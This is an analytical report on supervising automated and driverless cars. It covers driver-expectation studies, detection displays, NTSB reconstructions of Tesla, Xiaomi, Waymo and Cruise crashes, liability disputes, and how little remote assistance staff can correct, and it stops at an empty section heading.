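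Expectation affects what people notice even without automation. In a study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, viewers missed most of the rare hazards in road clips. Someone supervising a good automated system is looking for hazards that the system misses, which are even rarer. If a driver meets a stopped car once in 100 hours and the automation misses one in 1,000 of them, the driver has to intervene once in 100,000 hours, which is more than most people drive in a lifetime. Over those hours, a driver who habitually waits for the car to brake is almost always right to do so.

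### Does experience of failures help?

The experiments differ widely in how often people met a failure.

| Experiment | Silent failures per person | What the automation did wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | Up to 192, many of them mild | Drifted on a bend | Car left the road in 0.25% of trials |
| Louw and colleagues | 12 | Stopped controlling the car | Drivers took over every time; car crossed into another lane in 14% of cases |
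| Victor and colleagues | 1 | Did not respond to an object in the lane | 28% crashed while looking at it |

People did better where failures were common, as the expectation theory predicts. But those failures also gave drivers a clue, because a drifting car visibly starts to move wrongly, whereas a car that has failed to detect an obstacle keeps driving exactly as before.

The experiment by Louw and colleagues provides better evidence on frequency. Its average takeover time fell from 2.21 seconds at the first failure to 1.57 at the third. Reaction times in other research are consistent with this. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes work in which drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving when the automation did not respond to a braking car ahead. Drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it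 could brake about as quickly as in manual driving.

This is some of the best evidence against a purely pessimistic view. It is consistent with the study by Victor and colleagues, whose drivers had been told about the automation's limits but had just watched it work for half an hour. Experiencing failures may teach drivers things that instructions cannot, so carmakers could let new owners meet several failures in a simulator or on a closed track. It is less clear how long the lesson would last, since drivers who use a reliable system every day learn to expect it to work. The Ford driver in San Antonio, for example, knew his car well.

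Evidence from public roads is thinner. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 clips from video sites, each showing an automated car make a mistake such as a bad lane change or a late, sharp stop. More than 400 people took part in an online study of how viewers judge and respond to such scenes. The paper's highlights state that two-thirds of "drivers" failed to recognise the risk beforehand, but these were viewers who could not feel the car move and were in no danger, so they may have been less alert than real drivers. The clips also cannot show how often such mistakes happen, because people chose which ones to upload. The paper describes the cars as Level 3, although the clips were chosen to show drivers who had to monitor the system, which is a Level 2 role.

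### Showing drivers what the car detects

A silent failure would be easier to catch if the driver could see that the car's picture of the road was wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this with 48 drivers in a motion simulator. They divided the drivers among four versions of a display projected onto the road view:

- Coloured boxes and labels around everything the car had detected, such as blue for pedestrians and red for vehicles.
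- A green line showing the path the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds, with its stopping zone.
- Both the boxes and the line.
- No display.

Each driver faced six silent failures, three with a hazard in plain view and three with one hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. The display gave no alarm, and the only clue was a missing box or a green line that ran straight through the hazard.

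The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display. The overall average was 5.2, and the highest possible rating was 7. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the line rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the view was cluttered. The line had the largest effect on trust, raising it by about 16 points on its own and 21 points together with the boxes. The overall average for trust was 46.

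Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures in the analysis, and the type of display had no clear direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues then estimated each display's indirect effect through awareness, multiplying how much the display raised awareness by how strongly awareness predicted a takeover. For the boxes, this gives 0.84 × 0.51, or 0.43. The table compares each display with no display, in the units of their model, and a positive number means more takeovers. The last column is the sum of the other two.

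| Display | Effect through awareness | Remaining direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The effects through awareness are statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help mainly by making drivers more aware. But showing the planned path had no net effect, and the estimates of the direct effects are so imprecise that any of the displays could have helped or harmed. The study had 12 people per display, which the researchers estimate gave them only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

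The evidence linking awareness to takeover is also weaker than it looks, because drivers rated their own awareness after each event. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably give a higher rating than someone who has just hit one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. Only the evidence for the display's effect on awareness comes from comparing experimental groups.

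People who could see the car's plans trusted it more, but this may not be a benefit, because in every event they rated, the car was heading for a hazard it would not avoid. If drivers crash because they expect the car to act, a display that makes it seem more competent could make them wait longer to intervene.

The paper contradicts itself on night driving. The results show that awareness was 0.25 points lower at night, but the discussion says it was higher and describes a "night-time vigilance effect". The takeover data give little support for extra vigilance, since drivers took over less often at night and about 0.6 seconds later.

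The results also have practical limits. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or steered beyond a small threshold, so a driver could "succeed" without avoiding the hazard. On average, drivers took control 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop, so a driver who reacted later than average might still have hit something. The participants were 27.5 years old on average, were familiar with driver assistance, and practised on one silent failure before the test, which gave them good reason to look for missing boxes. On a real road, boxes might flicker or fail to appear around things that do not matter, and drivers could learn to ignore the gaps. A missing box also helps only drivers who are already looking at the pedestrian.

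Despite these weaknesses, showing drivers what the car has detected is promising because it helps them judge whether the car is right before it acts. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved responses to silent failures, so their own weak result for that display is not conclusive.

### Giving the driver more to do

Another approach is to keep drivers thinking about the road. Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University tested occasional conversational prompts about driving that require an answer. Shipman (2025) presents the results as encouraging in *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer*, though Bai and Feng note that earlier findings on such prompts were inconsistent. A question about the traffic has one advantage over a gaze-tracking camera, because a driver must understand the scene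 to answer it properly.

Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the computer acts as the backup. Victor and colleagues argue that a system should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. In a simulator study with 91 participants, de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology had some people supervise automation while others drove with a computer as backup. The computer took control only when an eye-tracking system judged that the driver was distracted, and it did not announce this, so that drivers would not come to rely on it. The supervisors missed more hazards than the drivers who had this backup.

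The arrangement avoids much of Bainbridge's irony, because the driver stays in practice and has no reason to expect the car to act. But it still depends on software to judge whether the driver is paying attention, and BlueCruise rated both Ford drivers as attentive just before they crashed.

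## Who is in control in the last seconds before a crash?

Researchers using a simulator know exactly when a driver takes over, but after a real crash, police and reporters often have to start from whether the automation was on, which can mislead them about who was in control. An automated car may keep control until it hits something, or return control too late for the driver to use it. A driver can also override one function, such as speed control, while the others keep running.

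### Three Autopilot deaths with no handback

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In three fatal crashes between 2016 and 2019, both functions were running at impact. None of the cars warned of the obstacle, and neither the cars nor the drivers braked for it.

Near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S doing 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's data contain no record that the system identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The driver last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, to raise the cruising speed, and the car travelled about 2.3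 miles after that without input from him.

Almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out in front of a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died in the same way. He had switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reports Tesla's explanation that the camera software did not consistently detect and track the truck, and that its detections never matched the radar's. Emergency braking required matching detections from both, and Tesla had not designed it for crossing traffic.

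In Mountain View, California, the car itself steered towards the obstacle. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was following another car along a motorway at about 65 mph. To its left, an exit lane split off, leaving a widening triangle of unused road between two painted lines, which engineers call a gore. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs what followed:

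- **5.9 seconds before impact, 560 feet away.** Autosteer turned the wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the gore.
- **3.9 seconds, 375 feet away.** The car was fully inside the gore. The cruise control no longer detected a car ahead, so it began to accelerate from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75.
- **Impact.** The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion that protected it, and the NTSB thinks the driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired it.

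Accelerating would have been correct in an empty lane, but the car was no longer in a lane. Tesla's engineers thought Autosteer had probably lost track of the lane briefly or followed the line on the left of the gore, which was less faded than the one on the right. The NTSB could not establish exactly why the car left its lane. The collision warning and emergency braking did not activate because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, not crash cushions.

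A driver who looked up when the car began to accelerate could still have stopped in time. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 0.8 g, the car would have stopped in about 320 of the 375 feet available, even after gaining speed while the driver reacted.

This driver also knew about the fault. According to the car's data, Autosteer had pulled left on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same place, and he had steered back within two seconds both times. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again". His hands were on the wheel both times, but on the day of the crash the system did not detect them for the last six seconds, and a game was open on his phone. This contrast supports the NTSB's view that he probably did not respond because he was distracted. Some experiments have found that experience helps drivers, but this case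 suggests that the benefit is limited, because a driver who knows where a system fails still has to be watching when it happens.

### Warnings about hands, not hazards

Two of the three drivers did receive warnings during their trips, but about their hands.

| | Williston | Mountain View | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last sign of the driver at the controls | 1 min 51 s before impact | About 6 s before impact | 7.7 s before impact |
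| Hands-off warnings | 7 on the trip, 6 of which progressed to a chime | 2 in the last 19 minutes, 1 of which progressed to a chime | None |
| Collision warning | None | None | None |
| Automatic emergency braking | None | None | None |

Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring torque, the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, and then a louder one. In Williston, it detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in 37 minutes of use. The louder chime never sounded, so the driver was evidently responding to the warnings, but only with brief touches.

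The timer was too slow to help in an emergency. In Mountain View, the first message would have appeared after three minutes without torque on the steering wheel. In Delray Beach, at 69 mph, it would have taken about 25 seconds, enough time for the car to travel more than 2,500 feet. Autosteer had been on for less than half that time, so the driver would not have received an alert even if his hands had been off the wheel throughout.

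Torque is also an ambiguous measure of whether a driver's hands are on the wheel. The NTSB's Williston report states that the weight of the hands is enough to register, while its Mountain View report states that hands can rest on the wheel without registering. If the Mountain View report is right, some of the time recorded as "hands-off" may have been hands-on. In either case, torque doesn't show whether the driver was looking at the road.

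For both Florida crashes, the NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to yield as the first cause and the Tesla driver's inattention, due to overreliance on the automation, as the second. For Mountain View, it listed Autopilot's steering first and the driver's lack of response second. The difference is sensible because the Florida cars failed to respond to a truck driver's mistake, whereas the Mountain View car created the danger. In all three cases, the NTSB also criticised a design that let the driver stop paying attention.

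Tesla left drivers to decide where to use Autosteer. It wrote in its manual that the feature was for motorways and other roads without cross traffic, but the software allowed it on any road with adequate lane markings, including the two in Florida. When the NTSB asked for a technical restriction, Tesla replied that a Level 2 system has no such limits because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This is consistent with how the SAE standard divides responsibility, but it makes the driver responsible for knowing when the car is in conditions it can't handle, and Autopilot gave the drivers in these crashes no sign that it was.

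### Control handed back too late

A collision warning can come too late to make much difference. In January 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot in Culver City, California, was following a vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla then accelerated, sounded a warning when it was about 22 feet from the fire engine, and hit it 0.49 seconds later at 31 mph. The driver reported no injuries.

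On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in China's Anhui province, and caught fire. All three university students in the car died. The car had been using Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that manages speed, lane changes and slip roads. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the crash happened in a roadwork zone.

Xiaomi published part of the car's log. The times below combine the log entries in Gizmochina (2025) with the Carscoops report that the driver took control one second after the alert.

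| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead while travelling at about 116 km/h |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and applies 31% braking |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers 1 degree right and increases braking to 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The distance between the alert and the impact follows from these figures. At 116 km/h a car covers 32.2 metres a second. Suppose it held that speed for the first second, then slowed steadily to 97 km/h, which gives an average of 29.6 metres a second. If *t* is the time in seconds between takeover and impact, the distance in metres is

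d = 32.2 + 29.6 × t.

According to the log, *t* is between one and three seconds, so the car travelled between 62 and 121 metres. The true range is slightly wider because the log gives only whole seconds.

Stopping from 116 km/h at 0.8 g takes about 66 metres. A driver who takes one second to react travels another 32 metres before braking, for a total of 98. If the alert came 62 metres from the barrier, nobody could have stopped in time. If it came 121 metres away, a driver who reacted in one second and braked fully could have stopped with about 20 metres to spare. KrASIA reports that the crash came three seconds after the takeover, which favours the longer distance, but the published log does not show which distance is correct.

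The driver did not brake fully. Slowing from 116 to 97 km/h in one to three seconds implies an average deceleration of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 g. But it would be unfair to treat this as the main explanation, because the driver had about a second to identify the obstacle and decide whether to stop or steer round it.

Whether the car leaves enough room for a normal reaction matters more than how quickly the driver reacts. This driver took over in about one second, faster than the average in the study by Louw and colleagues, so the handoff went well by the measure that many takeover experiments use. But at 116 km/h, a driver who took 2.18 seconds, the average for the distracted drivers in that study, would need about 136 metres to react and stop. The alert would have to come more than four seconds before the barrier.

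The driver had also received earlier alerts for apparently not holding the wheel, according to Fortune (2025). As in the Autopilot crashes, these alerts were about the driver's behaviour, not the roadworks.

The log comes from the manufacturer and has not been independently confirmed. In *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, Shen reports that Tongling's authorities set up a special investigation team. The authorities do not appear to have published a finding on the cause. A victim's mother said the doors locked after the crash, and Xiaomi said it could not verify whether they had worked. If the doors did lock, the impact alone may not fully explain the deaths.

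### Who was driving in Key Largo?

In a Tesla, the driver can press the accelerator to go faster than the speed Autopilot has set. While the pedal is down, the driver controls the speed, but Autopilot may still control the steering. When the driver releases the pedal, the car slows to its earlier limit.

This arrangement was at issue in a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla says McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

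In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla argued that the car had no defect and that a manufacturer should not pay for a driver's recklessness. According to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, Tesla's lawyers said the verdict "defies common sense" and objected to the use of Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot as evidence. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misrepresented what the system could do. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer told the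 jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people.

Tesla and the plaintiffs were partly answering different questions. If McGee's foot was on the accelerator, Tesla has a strong argument that he was responsible for the speed. But the override does not explain why he thought he could take his eyes off the road, and the plaintiffs' evidence about Tesla's claims is relevant to that question. A driver who trusts a car to steer and brake may search the floor for a dropped phone for longer than one who does not. It is hard to tell how much that trust contributed in McGee's case, since people also reach for phones in cars with no automation.

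Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed briefs supporting the company on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies argue that the verdict would create a legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

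### The house crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a T-junction in Katy, near Houston, and into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing inside. The driver told police he had been using Tesla's self-driving technology. Three days later, the Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described a car "using an automated driving feature" that had slammed into a home, but said the technology's role was unclear.

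Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied the same day on social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that the driver had pressed the accelerator "all the way to 100%", that the car reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash.

The NTSB's preliminary findings, published on 15 July, support the main part of that account. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The first reports were correct that FSD had been engaged, but on this evidence the crash was not a silent failure of the automation, because the driver had overridden it.

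Some coverage then overstated the case against the driver. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that the NTSB had found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

The data show that the driver overrode the car's speed control, but not whether he meant to. A pedal could stay down after the impact because the driver pressed it deliberately, mistook it for the brake, or was unconscious with his foot on it. The Next Web reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches don't show what he was doing that evening, though they might suggest that he was impatient with the system.

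An override is meant to let a person correct the automation, but it also works when the person is making the mistake. If the driver did pass out, investigators will have to ask whether the car should have allowed full acceleration towards the end of a residential street.

### A car that braked in Vallejo

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that any death involving FSD was a silent failure. At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old man who was apparently trying to cross Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the 26-year-old driver said FSD was on.

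The California Highway Patrol said the car's video showed the brakes coming on as the car steered left to avoid the man. The right front of the car still hit him. According to police, the car was going 70 mph at the collision, which suggests that the braking came very late.

On present evidence, this crash should not be called a silent failure, because either the software or the driver responded to the man before impact. The police have not said which. If FSD detected him and braked, it may have had too little time. If the driver braked because FSD had not reacted, the software may have missed him. NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility is a reason to check, but it is not evidence about this crash.

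### Why "was it engaged?" is a poor test

In Mountain View, the automation was engaged at impact and controlled both steering and speed. In Katy it was also engaged, but the driver controlled the speed with the pedal. In Tongling it was not engaged, although the driver had been in control for only one to three seconds. A count of crashes based only on whether the automation was engaged at impact would group Katy with Mountain View and record Tongling as ordinary manual driving.

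Such a count would also make systems that disengage just before a crash look safer. If a car hands over control one second before every collision, none of its crashes will be counted as happening with the automation engaged.

In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes if the automation had been in use at any point in the preceding 30 seconds, including when the system was off at impact. A car at 116 km/h travels nearly a kilometre in that time, so the rule would include a crash like the one in Tongling even if the alert had come much earlier.

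A window this long will include crashes that the automation did not cause. The Katy crash falls inside it, as would a crash by a driver who switched the system off 20 seconds earlier and then ran a red light. This is reasonable for a rule for choosing which crashes to examine, but the resulting totals are not counts of automation failures. The rule also depends on companies reporting on time. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into why Tesla apparently had not done so, according to the Associated Press.

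Investigators need a record of each function to work out who was in control. After Williston, the NTSB recommended that cars record the status of their automated controls, and how often and for how long the system and the driver operated them. In 2020, it classified the government's response as unacceptable. In Vallejo, records of the brake pedal and the software's braking commands could show whether the driver or the car reacted first.

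## What can a remote human monitor see and correct?

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over, so the companies that run these cars employ remote staff to help when one gets stuck. The staff can correct some mistakes, but the car normally has to contact them first, and it does not do so when its software has not detected the mistake.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they organise remote assistance. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox replied with unusually detailed letters. The letters are the companies' own accounts, addressed to a critic, and they leave several of Markey's questions unanswered.

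### How a request works

The vehicle usually starts the exchange with remote staff. When a Motional car encounters a confusing situation, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends the staff a description and a proposed plan. The person responding can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car's software then checks whether the manoeuvre is safe at that moment and controls the steering and braking.

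Remote staff rely on the vehicle's own sensors. Zoox gives its staff a tool that shows what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and the software's next planned action. Motional's staff can use the exterior cameras and sensors but not the ones in the cabin.

The answers that Waymo's staff give its cars vary widely in importance, from confirming that a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

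Six of the seven companies say their remote staff cannot drive the vehicle. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had not used the tool outside training. Tesla does allow remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph.

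In all other cases, the software keeps control. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report on the inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that every company said its software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

### Errors that produce no request

Remote staff at Waymo and Tesla depend on the software to detect that a car needs help, because Waymo's staff do not monitor cars for problems and Tesla's cannot connect to a car whenever they like. Remote assistants could hardly have helped Uber's car in Tempe, for example, because its software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

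A simple formula shows how much this limits remote assistance. Let *q* be the share of the software's errors about which the car asks for help, *r* the share of those requests that staff answer correctly, and *t* the share of correct answers that arrive in time. Then

share of errors corrected = *q* × *r* × *t*.

Suppose a fleet's software misreads 1,000 scenes and flags 300 of them for remote staff. If staff answer 95% correctly and 90% of those answers arrive in time, they correct about 26% of the errors. Perfect staff with an instant connection would correct only 30%. Correcting more than that would require the software to detect more of its own errors, which the runtime monitors described earlier are meant to do.

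Companies could have people watch every car continuously, but they would need far more staff. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives more than four million miles a week. If the cars average 20 mph, about 1,200 are moving at a typical moment, or about 17 for each agent. The monitors would also have to stay alert through long periods with nothing to correct, which people do poorly.

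### The school bus in Austin

Remote staff can also make matters worse when the car is right to hesitate. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

A school bus heading west had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop for these signals because the road was undivided. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

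An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car, heading east, passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

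The car's software did the hardest part correctly when it detected a possible hazard, stopped and asked about it. The stop and the question were justified, but the software received a wrong answer in the handoff, which left the car with no further reason to wait or ask again.

The NTSB has not reported what the agent saw or why they answered "No". The four cars that had already driven past may have made the bus look inactive. The question also combined two things, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It is unclear whether the agent could have answered "unsure".

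Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to be the main explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who do not need a US licence work in the Philippines. The NTSB describes no moment during the stop when the signals were off, so a slightly outdated picture should still have shown them.

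### Why the car did not reject the answer

Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject bad advice. The criticism is fair, but cars can reject some kinds of bad advice more easily than others. If a person suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it, the software can reject the path. In Austin, the person supplied a fact the software was already uncertain about, so it had less basis for overruling the answer. The car needed to wait because a child might cross, but the bus was on the other side of the road and the car's own lane may well have been clear.

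The software could still have treated the answer as evidence and weighed it against what its cameras detected. Suppose a car stops for 1,000 buses, its cameras estimate a 90% chance each time that the signals are active, and 900 of the buses do have active signals. Staff answer 99% of the questions correctly. They wrongly answer "No" for 9 of the 900 buses with active signals and rightly answer "No" for 99 of the 100 with inactive signals. Of the 108 "No" answers, 9 are wrong, or about 8%.

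Whether 8% is low enough to proceed depends on how bad each mistake would be, as it did for emergency braking in the Fords. If driving past an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance of active signals is above about 1%, so it should keep waiting even after a "No" from someone who is right 99% of the time. A second "No" from another person would reduce the chance to about 0.1% if the two people's errors were independent, but they might not be, because both people would be looking at the same pictures.

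The NTSB has not published the software's confidence or explained how the software used the answer, so the real numbers could be quite different. Still, a second check would have suited the school-bus case because the car was already stopped and waiting longer would have done little harm.

The incident was one of several in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, some of them after a December 2025 recall meant to fix the problem. The NTSB is still working to determine the probable cause. Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

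### A misread collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The car started moving again before its remote staff could respond.

Cruise (2024) released two reviews it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reviews' timelines. Koopman had no separate data from the car, and he advises readers to assume that both reviews present Cruise as favourably as possible.

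The woman was crossing 5th Street at about 9:29 p.m., against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman enters the crosswalk |
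| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Cruise car begins to send steering and braking commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | Cruise car hits her; software records a side collision |
| 1.78 | 0 | Cruise car stops |
| 1.83 | | It starts to move again and drags her |
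| 5.8 | | Software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | Cruise car stops for good |

Before the crash, the software tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and its forecasts of their paths were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, and did not account for what might happen if they hit each other.

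Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that the car would have avoided her if it had called for braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Nissan hit her about two seconds before that point. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because people typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

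### Why the car moved again

The software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact occurred, which it worked out from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, although the front bumper had hit her.

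The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was after a frontal collision, but Cruise had designed it to respond to a side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. It was already in that lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software did not treat the position as a place to stop, and the car set off again.

Her feet and lower legs were visible in the left-side camera's view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement and one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

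Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car had located the woman incorrectly, and it carried out the manoeuvre that suited the wrong position. Exponent also says an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

### What Cruise's remote staff saw and could do

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona. The car automatically sent them a three-second video of the collision, and they connected to its live cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one saw the "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

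The car stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again, too briefly for a remote monitor to look at a picture and decide what to do.

A rough calculation shows that a person could have changed little. Suppose signals take 0.3 seconds to travel to the person and back, and the person needs 1.5 seconds to react, which Exponent gives as enough for most drivers when a hazard is obvious and directly ahead. If staff connected five seconds after impact and had a button to stop the car, their command would have taken effect at 6.8 seconds, a second after the software had begun to stop the car. Even someone already watching at impact could not have stopped the car until 1.8 seconds, just as it was about to set off.

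The better remedy is to keep the car still until a person has checked. Koopman recommends this, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that it could have avoided the dragging entirely. A stationary car can block traffic, and Koopman points out that Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars. But a short wait after a collision with an unidentified object is justified when someone may be under the wheels.

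In a more recent crash, too, the remote agent acted only after the collision and had no realistic chance to help avoid it. In Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car braking from 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped cars near a school. She had minor injuries. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), states that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

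However, Waymo has not made this order a general rule. It told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without human confirmation. It did not explain how a car would first check that nobody was underneath.

### A second handoff, between people

Remote staff can also fail to pass on what they know. Cruise's incident team at first classed the San Francisco crash as minor, even though a person had landed on the bonnet. Internal notes attribute that description to remote assistance. Cruise raised the crash to its highest level of severity about two hours later. An engineer worked out from the remote assistance centre's data that the car had dragged the person, and sent the first company-wide message about it at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash.

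The surviving evidence does not fully support Koopman's conclusion that the contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once. The notes show that one person saw the woman hit and another saw the car pull over, but neither quotation mentions the car dragging her. Quinn Emanuel could not settle the question because one of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) also reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

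The remote staff had seen enough to call an ambulance, but Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did so. A bystander called one about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still, which was probably the most useful thing the staff could do at that point.

### How far does a car travel while a person reacts?

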